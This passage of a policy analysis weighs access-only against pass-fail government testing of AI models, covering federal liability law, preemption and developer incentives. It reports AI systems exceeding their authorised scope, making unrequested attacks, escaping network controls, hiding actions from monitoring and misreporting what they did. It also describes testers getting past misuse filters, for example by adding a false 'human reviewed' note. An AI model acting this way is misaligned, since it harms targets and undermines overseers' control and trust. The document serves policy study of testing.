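The analogy is also limited because a clause in Alder's contract binds Alder but doesn't by itself bind federal employees. The mandatory duty would have to come from a statute, regulation or agency policy. A hospital that defeated the exception would still have to show that state law gave the testers a duty to protect it, and that their failure caused its loss even though a criminal carried out the attack. In the *Varig* litigation, the lower courts found such a duty in California's "Good Samaritan" rule, which can make people liable for careless safety inspections they undertake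 for others.

The exception strongly protects the government when officials have a choice, as Madoff's victims found when they sued over the SEC's repeated failure to follow up on complaints. In *Molchatsky v. United States* (2013), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the exception covered even the SEC's "regrettable inaction". Another appeals court dismissed a similar suit because the plaintiffs could not identify a mandatory policy or guideline that SEC staff had broken, according to Klein's summary in *Baer v. U.S*. Those investors might have had a better chance against an agency with stricter rules for its staff.

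### Buyers who relied on a wrong result

The misrepresentation exception can also protect the government, even when officials had no discretion. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple paid $24,000 for a house that a federal housing agency had appraised at $22,750. Large cracks appeared within a month. A trial court found that the house had been worth only $16,000, that a careful appraiser would have noticed the structural defects, and that the couple had relied on the appraisal in good faith. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against them because their loss came from wrong information, and the exception covers careless mistakes as well as lies.

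A company would probably face the same obstacle if it bought Alder's model because of a mistaken government report and then lost money because the model was worth less than it had paid. It would not matter much whether the report recorded a pass or only listed findings.

The *Neustadt* opinion also describes an earlier case that closely resembles a pass-fail contract. A company agreed to sell tomato paste to the government, on condition that the paste met FDA standards. The FDA sampled the paste and allowed it into the country, so the company accepted it from its supplier. When the company delivered it, federal officials inspected the paste again, found that it failed the standards, and ordered it destroyed. The company sued over the careless first inspection and lost because of the misrepresentation exception. Alder could suffer a similar loss if testers wrongly told it that its model had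 passed and it turned down other work as a result. It might still have a claim under its contract, depending on what the government had promised.

The government has less protection when it supervises work than when it only reports on it. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), a federal agency had lent a woman money to build a house and had the right to inspect the work and reject anything defective. The house had serious defects. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the misrepresentation exception did not bar her claim because she was complaining about careless supervision rather than false information. An agency that approved Alder's repair plan, watched the repairs and retested the model would be closer to the agency in *Block* than one that only sent Alder a report.

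Courts sometimes disagree on whether careless certification counts as negligence or misrepresentation. In the *Varig* litigation, an appeals court treated it as negligence, and the Supreme Court then decided the case on the discretionary function exception. But *Memorandum Opinion and Order* classified a claim over the careless certification of an aircraft engine as misrepresentation. The government's exposure to lawsuits over AI testing therefore looks small under either condition, though somewhat larger under a pass-fail condition with fixed rules, and it is uncertain how a court would treat the first such case.

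### Whether a developer could use the test as a defence

Alder's best outcome would be for federal testing to block lawsuits under state law altogether. Two cases against Medtronic show when federal review of a medical device has that effect. Both depended on a 1976 statute that bars states from holding a device to safety requirements different from the federal ones.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed Lora Lohr to sue Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the device because it was "substantially equivalent" to older ones already on the market. Such reviews took about 20 hours on average, and the FDA had told Medtronic not to treat the decision as an endorsement of the device's safety. The Court reasoned that the review had imposed no specific federal safety requirements on the design.

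*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The FDA had given the device full premarket approval, a review of safety and effectiveness that took about 1,200 hours on average. The manufacturer then had to make the device almost exactly as approved. The Court held that the statute barred Riegel's claims because a jury that found the approved design unsafe would in effect impose a different requirement.

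An access-only condition resembles *Lohr*, but gives a developer even less protection from lawsuits because the testers decide nothing. A pass-fail condition looks more like *Riegel*, especially if it requires particular safeguards and forbids changes without a retest. But both cases were decided under the 1976 law, which bars some state claims about medical devices, and no general federal statute does the same for state safety claims about AI models. A contract between Alder and a federal agency also can't take away a hospital's right to sue Alder.

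Congress could change this. In March 2026 the White House recommended legislation to create a single national standard for AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. If Congress passed such a standard and barred conflicting state requirements, developers would have a reason to want detailed federal approval. Injured people could then lose a remedy against the developer without gaining one against the government, because the government's exceptions to liability would still apply.

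A second defence is available to some companies that build products to the government's design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash at sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three things are true:

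1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Testing helps Alder most with the third condition. If Alder gave officials full access and reported the attack code, it could hardly be accused of hiding the danger. The first condition is much harder to meet, because testing a finished model is not the same as approving its design. The Court gave the example of an official who orders a stock helicopter by model number. The government then has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens, so the defence would not apply. Most agencies buy AI models in much the same way.

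The defence would apply more readily if the government had specified the feature that caused the harm. Under GSA's first draft clause, for example, an agency might have ordered Alder to remove a particular refusal. If someone was then hurt because the model complied with a request, Alder could argue that the government had chosen that design. The argument would be much weaker for the commercial version, which kept its refusals. Courts have also disagreed about how far the defence extends beyond military equipment.

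The SAFETY Act of 2002 offers the most explicit protection. Congress passed it after the 11 September attacks to encourage companies to develop anti-terrorism technology. If the Department of Homeland Security designates a product under the Act, the Act limits the seller's liability to an amount of insurance that the department sets. If the department also certifies the product, after a closer review of its safety and performance, courts presume that the government contractor defence applies. A plaintiff can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in submitting information to the department.

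This is an example of the government testing a product and reducing its maker's liability as a result, but it covers only claims arising from acts of terrorism in which someone used the technology for defence, response or recovery. It could suit a model that an agency uses to protect a power grid, but not one that criminals used to attack it. The developer would also have to apply to the department, since giving CAISI access or passing a test under an ordinary contract wouldn't automatically bring the protection.

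Without one of these special protections, the test would only be evidence. Alder could tell a jury that it had acted responsibly by submitting its model, and a pass would support that argument more than participation alone. If the hospital's lawyers could get the report, they could use it to show that Alder knew about the attack code before the launch. Skipping the test could also put a developer at a disadvantage. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to become de facto standards of care, so Birch might have to explain why it refused a test that its competitors took.

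### Blame without liability

The SEC paid Madoff's victims nothing in these cases, but winning in court did little for its reputation. The Second Circuit dismissed the suit but expressed sympathy for the investors and "antipathy for the SEC's conduct". By then Kotz's office had searched about 3.7 million emails, questioned 122 people and written a report of more than 450 pages, and Kotz had testified about it before a Senate committee.

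Some of the most damaging findings concerned information the SEC could easily have used. Examiners drafted a letter asking for independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time and didn't know it until he told one of them. The NSA and CAISI could make the same mistake if both tested a model without sharing their findings.

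An access-only condition particularly exposes the government to this kind of blame. If someone used Alder's model to attack a hospital, investigators would find that the government had described the weakness in a dated report and then done nothing. Officials could correctly reply that the contract had not required them to do anything, but that would sound like admitting the testing was pointless. If they had never tested the model, critics could blame them for not looking, but not for ignoring a specific warning.

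This is a stronger objection to access-only testing than the fear of lawsuits, but the agency could address it by requiring a named official to respond in writing to each serious finding within, say, ten days. The official could choose to warn the people at risk, restrict the agency's own use, or explain why neither was necessary. Under *Varig* and *Berkovitz*, a considered decision not to act would probably be protected, while a failure to respond at all might not be.

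Under a pass-fail condition, the officials who approved a model would get most of the blame if it caused harm. That gives them a reason to be careful, but also a reason to fail doubtful models, since a Senate committee is unlikely to investigate the rejection of a harmless one.

### Disclaimers, narrow statements and expiry dates

The government could state that testing is not approval, but *Neustadt* suggests that people may rely on the test anyway. The couple's appraisal document stated, with emphasis, that the appraised value "does not establish sales price", yet the trial court found that they had relied on the appraisal. The government won because of the misrepresentation exception, not the disclaimer. A disclaimer could do more to weaken a developer's defence. In *Lohr*, the FDA's refusal to endorse the pacemaker was consistent with the Court's view that the agency had not reviewed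 its safety in depth.

Specific information seems to work better than a general warning. Schwartz and Woloshin also ran a randomised trial in which participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, only one of which had been shown to reduce heart attacks. Without an explanation, 59% chose that drug, compared with 71% of those given a short note about what was and wasn't known about the other drug. The note helped, but almost three in ten people who saw it still chose the drug with weaker evidence.

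A comparable statement about Alder's model might read: "CAISI tested version 4 for help with cyberattacks over 20 days in March. It found one serious weakness, which the developer has not fixed. It did not test medical uses." A hospital could learn far more from this than from "tested by the US government". But some findings would help attackers, and some tests are classified. The government could leave out the method of attack and still disclose the version, the subjects, the dates and whether any serious finding was still unresolved. If even that was too sensitive, the contract could forbid Alder from mentioning the test in its advertising.

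GSA has long used a contract clause that restricts advertising implying government endorsement. A testing clause could go further by allowing Alder to mention the test only if it published the government's whole summary alongside. Alder could then advertise a good result, but it couldn't present a bad one as a credential by leaving out the findings. This rule matters more under an access-only condition, because companies with bad results keep their contracts and can still describe themselves as tested.

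Expiry dates would limit reliance on outdated test results. The Boeing 707 in *Varig* had a 15-year-old design certificate when it caught fire. The buyer of the second aircraft in the case, a small air taxi that burned and crashed in 1968, had relied partly on a certificate for its cabin heater. AI models change much faster than aircraft, and new ways around their safeguards can appear even when the model stays the same. Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. A sensible contract rule would end Alder's right to advertise a result after six months, or earlier if Alder substantially changes the model or someone discovers a serious new weakness.

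Ending the agency's permission to use the model on the same date would be riskier. If the testers were behind schedule, a claims office could lose a working system for reasons unrelated to safety. If the rule required the office to stop and a manager kept using the system, the manager would be breaking a mandatory rule of the kind that removed the government's protection in *Berkovitz*. The agency could avoid both problems by letting a named official extend the permission for a short, fixed period, with written reasons, while Alder's right to advertise the old result still ended on time.

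## Whether access without consequences changes what developers do

Under an access-only condition, Alder keeps its contract whether or not it repairs the flaw that lets its model write attack code. It might still make the repair, for any of five reasons:

| Reason to act | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| The developer learns of a flaw it had missed | A report detailed enough to reproduce the flaw, and a developer that wants it gone |
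| Officials press the developer in private | A named official who follows up and has something to offer or withhold |
| The findings become public | Publication under the model's name, while people are still deciding whether to use it |
| Buyers give evaluation credit | Enough federal business at stake to repay the cost of taking part |
| The developer fears a later sanction | A power that the government might plausibly use, and officials who know about the finding |

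When CAISI stopped issuing public reports on the models it tests, developers lost most of the public pressure to act on its findings. Private pressure weakened too, because an official who wants a fix can no longer point out that the finding will soon be published. An agency can still give a bidder evaluation credit for taking part in testing, since the bidder can prove that it did, but an agency that wanted to reward good results would have to get them from CAISI privately.

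The other two reasons depend less on publication. CAISI's testing continued internally, as Tillipman noted, so developers can still learn from their own reports. Officials can still act on what they know, though members of Congress and state attorneys general have less information.

### Flaws that developers fixed

The clearest case of a fix after a government test involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browses websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI understand the product's design. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two security weaknesses. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

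CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. Then its testers combined the weaknesses with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. No contract depended on the result, but the attack was new to OpenAI and its own customers would have been the victims. CAISI appears to have found the attack after the release, so if a contract clause had ended the testers' access on launch day, they could have missed it.

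AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025, AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse, continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says some led to product fixes, while others led it to enforce its policies differently or retrain its filters. OpenAI also says AISI concluded that the whole system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, anyone developing a general bypass would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account.

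Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published the same day, 12 September 2025, describes tests of the filters that the company uses to catch misuse, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers got past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched it. They also found a general bypass that disguised harmful conversations. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of attack, which is the largest change in any of these cases. The company does not separate CAISI's findings from AISI's, so it is unclear how much CAISI contributed.

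A smaller change followed AISI's July 2026 test, in which agents attacked systems outside the simulated networks. AISI told OpenAI about the attacks on 3 August, nine days after the test began, and OpenAI promised clearer procedures for reporting and escalating such incidents. The promise covered outside evaluations in general, so AISI's warning was probably only one reason for it.

### Fixes that would have come anyway, and findings that led nowhere

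These accounts come from the companies themselves, and both had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. Even if the accounts are accurate, someone else might have found the same flaws a little later. OpenAI had more than 5,000 hours of other testing done on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report weaknesses.

The ChatGPT Agent case is the hardest to explain away like this, because CAISI's own experts nearly dismissed the weaknesses as harmless, and less persistent testers might have stopped there. OpenAI also gave AISI help that no outsider gets, by letting it read the reasoning of the models that monitor misuse and by switching off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This makes it more likely that AISI found flaws others would have missed, but it also made some of those flaws less urgent, since a criminal without the same access would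 have struggled to find them.

CAISI could get a better answer by running an experiment. It could randomly select half of the minor flaws that put nobody in danger, report those to the developer at once, and withhold the rest for 60 days. If the developer fixed nearly as many of the withheld flaws as the reported ones in that time, the reports would be having little effect.

Findings that developers ignored are even harder to count, because companies have little reason to disclose them. When NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, it named no improvement that had followed from them. Dividing the known fixes by 40 wouldn't produce a meaningful fix rate, since one evaluation can find ten flaws or none. CAISI could publish how many serious flaws it had reported, how many developers had fixed within 90 days, and how many they had declined to fix, while giving attackers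 almost no useful information.

GPT-6 Astra comes closest to a public example of a bad result that did not stop a release. Before OpenAI launched the model in September, AISI had seen it carry out unrequested attacks in simulations. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The launch doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored AISI, which had tested the model without its standard safeguards. OpenAI may have strengthened those safeguards because of the findings, or it may have changed nothing. The public can't tell which, and an access-only condition would not change that.

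### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

All the documented fixes required little sacrifice compared with giving up a product. In August and September 2026, OpenAI made much larger sacrifices, which public accounts attribute to its own security incidents and internal tests.

OpenAI had already paused some training in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 20 September, a research model in training got around network controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It then halted training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they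 found, and resumed training on 1 October, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports.

On 28 September, during that pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users accurately what it had done. It was less honest about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

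None of these accounts credits CAISI or AISI with the pauses or the cancellation. AISI may have had some influence, because it had tested GPT-6 Astra weeks earlier and its findings concerned the same fault. But OpenAI was under other pressures, any of which might have made a risky launch look unwise. Mother Jones reports that it was investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents and had just apologised for hacking Australian government websites. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party.

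OpenAI's cancellation of Astra 6.1 supports part of the case for access-only testing, because the company gave up a launch that no government rule prevented. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but considers it negligent to leave such decisions to a private company. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and he expects trailing companies to have even stronger incentives to release whatever they have.

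In effect, OpenAI applied its own pass mark. A government finding can lead a company to stop a release if the company has such a mark and intends to keep to it, but at other companies the finding is only advice. An access-only contract could therefore require Alder to state its own release standard in advance. If testers then found that the model fell short and Alder released it anyway, Alder would have to explain why in writing. The contract would still attach no penalty to the test result.

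In a similar arrangement in 2026, the private evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes. A contract could give government testers the right to check fixes, even if the developer faced no consequences when a fix failed.

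### What a sanction added in the case of Fable 5

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 gives some idea of how a developer behaves when a finding has consequences. Amazon researchers got around the safeguards on Fable 5, and the Commerce Department responded with export controls. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, and promised the government early access to models that advance capabilities in security-sensitive areas. Commerce lifted the controls but reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

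A threat makes a developer work on the finding it is attached to, whether or not that finding matters most. The sanction clearly made Anthropic focus on the flaw, but it is less clear that the flaw deserved so much attention. Many less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model tested could produce the same attack demonstration. The new filter also rejected more harmless programming requests. OpenAI fixed the more clearly dangerous ChatGPT Agent flaw in a day without any sanction.

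A proposed law can also encourage cooperation. Representative Josh Gottheimer called again on 17 November for mandatory reviews, arguing that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers that want to avoid his bill have a reason to make voluntary testing look successful. Tillipman saw the same motive in their welcome for Executive Order 14409. This incentive would weaken if the bill clearly had no chance of passing.

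### What inspections changed in factories and workplaces

Regulators in other fields have sometimes chosen at random which companies to inspect, so researchers can compare inspected companies with similar uninspected ones. Nobody has yet been able to do this for AI developers.

The closest parallel is an experiment with 960 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for about half of the plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Inspectors recorded more violations at those plants, but the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them. The plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often, and their average emissions did not fall significantly.

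The researchers attributed the weak effect to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. They estimated that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The effect of the lack of penalties is hard to separate from that of the targeting, because the regulator reserved severe penalties for extreme polluters and the random visits found few of them. CAISI might similarly achieve more by testing a few worrying models repeatedly than by testing every new model once.

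The extra inspections in Gujarat were close to access without sanctions, because they brought scrutiny without much extra punishment. But the plants knew that the regulator could close them. A developer under a pure access-only contract would face a weaker threat, so the Gujarat result is discouraging for such contracts.

An earlier experiment by the same team shows how much test results depend on the tester. Gujarat required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that under the usual system the auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% were. For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of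 their readings. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

These auditors became 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. The regulator could punish plants based on an audit, so the experiment cannot show what honest testing would do without the threat of sanctions. It does give a reason to prefer government testers to the auditors that companies will hire under the White House accord.

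*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found a clearer benefit in California. It compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety regulator had inspected at random with 409 similar, eligible ones that it had not picked. Injury rates fell 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with no sign of lost jobs or sales. However, the inspectors could fine employers and order repairs, so this study is the least similar of the three to access without sanctions.

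Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the effect of a fine from the effect of the inspection itself in *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections*, using data on manufacturers in Pennsylvania. Inspections that ended in a penalty reduced injuries by 19% to 24% a year over the next two years, while inspections without a penalty had no detectable effect. Inspectors tend to fine the workplaces with the most problems to fix, so the comparison may overstate the fine's effect.

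On this evidence, a developer that faced no penalty would do little with a test report. But factory owners usually know that they are polluting, cleaning up costs them money, and most of the harm falls on other people. OpenAI didn't know about the hole in ChatGPT Agent, could close it in a day, and would have lost customers if criminals had found it first. Alder's case is in between. Like OpenAI, it didn't know about the flaw in its model, but the repair takes two months, and the likely victims are server operators who have never bought anything from Alder. An access-only condition is most likely to leave this kind of flaw unrepaired.

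### What evaluation credit can buy

Tillipman thinks a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first than a formal requirement, because companies adjust to it before anyone announces a mandate. Its effect depends on how much a company expects to gain compared with what testing costs. Suppose evaluation credit raises Alder's chance of winning the $50 million contract from 40% to 60%. That is worth $10 million in expected revenue, or $2 million in profit if Alder keeps a fifth of what it earns. This is probably enough to persuade Alder to accept testing if it only has to give CAISI access to the model and answer questions. It is far too little if testing delays a commercial launch by 30 days, which at $2 million a day could cost Alder up to $60 million.

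The advantage also disappears once every bidder takes part, although any bidder that stays out is then at a disadvantage. This encourages developers to submit their models but gives them no reason to fix the problems testers find, because Alder gets its five points whether or not it fixes them.

An agency could split the credit, giving two points for access and three for repairing any serious flaw before the award. Alder would then have tied with Birch at 87 until it fixed the attack code, and won with 90 afterwards. Someone would have to judge whether the repair worked, so this has some of the difficulties of a pass mark, but a bidder wrongly judged to have failed would lose three points instead of its eligibility.

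### Enforcing the duty to give access

A contract without a pass mark still needs a penalty for withholding the model. The obvious penalty is termination for default, which in national security work could affect more than one contract. Tillipman describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that tells defence and intelligence agencies to terminate, where lawful, their contracts with firms whose conduct shows a pattern inconsistent with its AI policies. The memorandum also covers firms that serve those agencies as subcontractors. Terminating a contract because a model arrived two weeks late would be excessive, so a clause could instead let the agency withhold Alder's $2 million monthly payment until the model arrived.

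A developer that only appears to comply is harder to deal with. Alder could submit a version that behaves better than the one it sells, or certify that it has reported every known incident when it has not. The False Claims Act covers this kind of conduct. A company that knowingly makes false claims for federal payment, or acts in reckless disregard of the truth, can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Its employees can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, which matters because few people outside Alder would know which version the testers had received.

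Suppose Alder falsely certifies that CAISI has the current model and then bills the agency for six more months. If a court treated the whole $12 million as the government's loss, Alder would owe $36 million before penalties. The court might instead subtract the value of the claims summaries the agency received, which would make the sum much smaller.

The Act would not punish Alder for a bad result, an honest mistake or an open refusal. The false statement also has to be material, meaning that it matters to the government's decision to pay. In the leading case, *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a clinic had billed Medicaid for treatment by staff without the proper licences. The Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not settle whether it is material. If the government knows about a violation and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that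 the requirement is not material.

Tillipman reports that the Department of Energy already treats compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles as "material" to award and payment. Similar wording in a testing clause would help, but much less if contracting officers kept paying Alder in full after learning that it had withheld a model.

Certificates also go out of date, and a Senate bill suggests a way to renew them. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601 on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would cover companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did. The second option would cover resellers that had developed nothing themselves, which GSA's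 clause does not.

These contractors would report on how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of their models, and would disclose incidents such as espionage or sabotage. They would submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees in Congress.

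The bill concerns security and would not require anyone to submit a model for testing, but its certification schedule would suit a duty to give testers access. Over a 25-month contract, Alder would certify once with its bid and about eight times afterwards. Each time, a named executive would have to confirm that testers had the current version. Each deadline would give worried employees a chance to object, and any false certificate would add to Alder's exposure under the False Claims Act. Notice to Congress could also replace some of the pressure lost with CAISI's public reports, because legislators could ask what the developer had done about a finding.

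### Whether a pass mark would make developers less candid

The 2025 fixes depended on developers giving testers more than a working model. Anthropic supplied versions of its model ranging from fully protected to unprotected, live scores from its filters, and documents that included known weaknesses. Anthropic says this let testers focus on likely weaknesses instead of searching at random. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI, and the two teams met about once a week.

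Under an award gate, Alder would be more likely to lose the contract if it gave testers a list of its known weaknesses. Suppose testers have a 30% chance of finding a disqualifying flaw unaided and an 80% chance with Alder's internal documents. If the contract is worth $10 million in profit, handing over the documents costs Alder $5 million on average. A pass mark would therefore give Alder a reason to supply only what the clause required and to send lawyers to the weekly meetings. Under an access-only condition, handing over the documents would cost Alder nothing under the contract, and it would get an expert review of its security.

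A clause could require the documents too, and the False Claims Act would discourage Alder from lying about them. But no clause can make an engineer mention a suspicion that nobody has written down. Contract drafters would also find it hard to specify informal help, such as building a new configuration because the last test turned up something odd.

The loss of candour would matter more where the government relies on a developer's own figures. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill of August 2026, would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal measurements of how much AI research their systems do without human review. MeriTalk reports that taking part would remain voluntary. A developer has several defensible ways to calculate such a figure, and would have good reason to choose the one that gave the lowest number if a contract depended on the result.

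Access-only testing doesn't guarantee candour either. A test report can still be used in a lawsuit, and after the export controls on Fable 5, any developer might hesitate to tell officials about a serious flaw. The developers most worth testing may also be the least forthcoming. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered for their tests, and a company that gives access only because its contract requires it may never offer the same help. A pass-fail test could even encourage openness in a developer that is confident in its model and wants to show that its confidence is justified.

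Aviation combines candid reporting with strict standards. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally agrees not to use the reports to punish them, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. The FAA still certifies pilots and aircraft. A government that wanted a pass mark for AI could likewise use two teams. One would run the fixed tests that decided the contract. The other would explore the model with the developer's help and would not tell the contracting officer what the developer volunteered.

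However, the government might then approve a model while some of its own staff knew of a serious flaw. The exploratory team would need permission to break confidentiality when a flaw put people in immediate danger, and a developer would have to know in advance what counted as immediate. Alder's attack code, which works against a common type of server, would probably qualify.

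## Whether the government could hold to a failing result

A pass mark gives Alder a reason to repair its model only if Alder would lose something it cares about by failing and the agency would enforce the failing result. The result also has to survive a challenge, which depends largely on whether officials reached it fairly. No agency has yet failed a frontier model under a contract test, but in 2026 the government twice excluded an American developer's products on other grounds. Both cases show how officials behave when they exclude a supplier they also want.

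### What a developer would lose

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. Even if OpenAI earned the full $200 million in one year, that would be less than 0.3% of the reported figure. The government may also spend less than the full amount, and Anthropic's agreement spread it over two years. Alder's contract, at $24 million a year, would equal about 0.03% of OpenAI's reported revenue.

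For a smaller developer with $1 billion in annual revenue, $200 million would be a fifth of that revenue. Small developers would therefore fear losing a contract much more than the largest ones would, although the largest ones usually have the most capable models.

The usual reply is that federal terms affect far more than the federal contract. Agencies buy models through cloud providers, integrators build them into other products, and private buyers copy the government's requirements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, contains a rare estimate of the revenue at stake. Anthropic said that a full exclusion would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion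 would be ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The government did not rebut the estimate, though a company suing over an exclusion has a reason to estimate high.

An ordinary failing result would cost a company much less than Anthropic's estimate, which assumed an order barring every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised such an order. Formal debarment is narrower: it generally stops contractors from giving a debarred company subcontracts worth more than $45,000, but it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include a standard AI model. A failing result for one model under one contract would restrict even less of a company's business.

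The size of the penalty needed also depends on what the government asks for. In February 2026, Anthropic risked all its federal business rather than drop two restrictions that it considered essential to its purpose. In June, the government cut off Anthropic's newest models from the whole market, and the company built a new filter within weeks. Repairing Alder's flaw is much more like building a filter than giving up a principle, so a modest penalty might be enough to get Alder to do it. If the agency published the failing result, the reaction of banks and hospitals could matter more to Alder than the contract.

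### Whether an agency would waive a fail

The agencies that rely most on a model would find it hardest to give up. When President Trump told agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA suspended them on USAi and the government's personnel office blocked access the same day. The Pentagon, which used Claude in national security work, gave itself six months to remove it, even though it was calling Anthropic a security risk.

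The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after excluding it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case against Anthropic told the company that they were "very close" to an agreement. By mid-April, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In May, the Pentagon's technology chief described Mythos as a separate issue from the exclusion, according to a CNBC report that Sexton cites. If officials made an exception for a useful model from a supplier they had publicly denounced, they would probably also make one for a useful model that had failed a technical test.

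Weapons testing has a longer record. Federal law stops a major weapons programme from moving to full-rate production until operational testing is complete and the Pentagon's testing director has reported the results to Congress. The law does not require the weapon to pass, so the programme can go ahead after a bad report if someone is willing to defend the decision.

Even this requirement did little to slow purchases of the F-35 fighter. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, the manufacturer had delivered more than 900 aircraft to the United States and its allies under the "low-rate" label. The testing office had reported for years that the aircraft were less reliable than the armed services required. Cancelling the F-35 would have left the services without a replacement, whereas a claims office can often go back to an older AI model or use another company's.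 An agency that has built a classified system around one model is in a position closer to the Pentagon's.

A separate rule covers live-fire tests, which check how well a weapon system and its crew survive an attack. Full-scale testing is the normal requirement, but the defence secretary can waive it by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The secretary must also explain how the Pentagon will assess survivability instead.

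If waivers are common, developers will count on them. Suppose Alder expects $10 million in profit from its contract, a repair costs $6 million, and leaving the flaw alone would mean a certain fail. If Alder is sure the agency will enforce the fail, it should pay for the repair. If it thinks the chance of a waiver is 50%, its expected loss from skipping the repair is $5 million, which is less than the repair costs.

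A contract could still allow waivers without making them routine. Each waiver could require written reasons from a named official, cover only particular tasks, and expire after 60 days. The agency would notify Congress of each waiver, and a more senior official would have to approve a second one. These limits would let an official defending networks during an attack keep a failed model running, but would prevent a claims office from keeping one for two years to avoid the inconvenience of changing suppliers.

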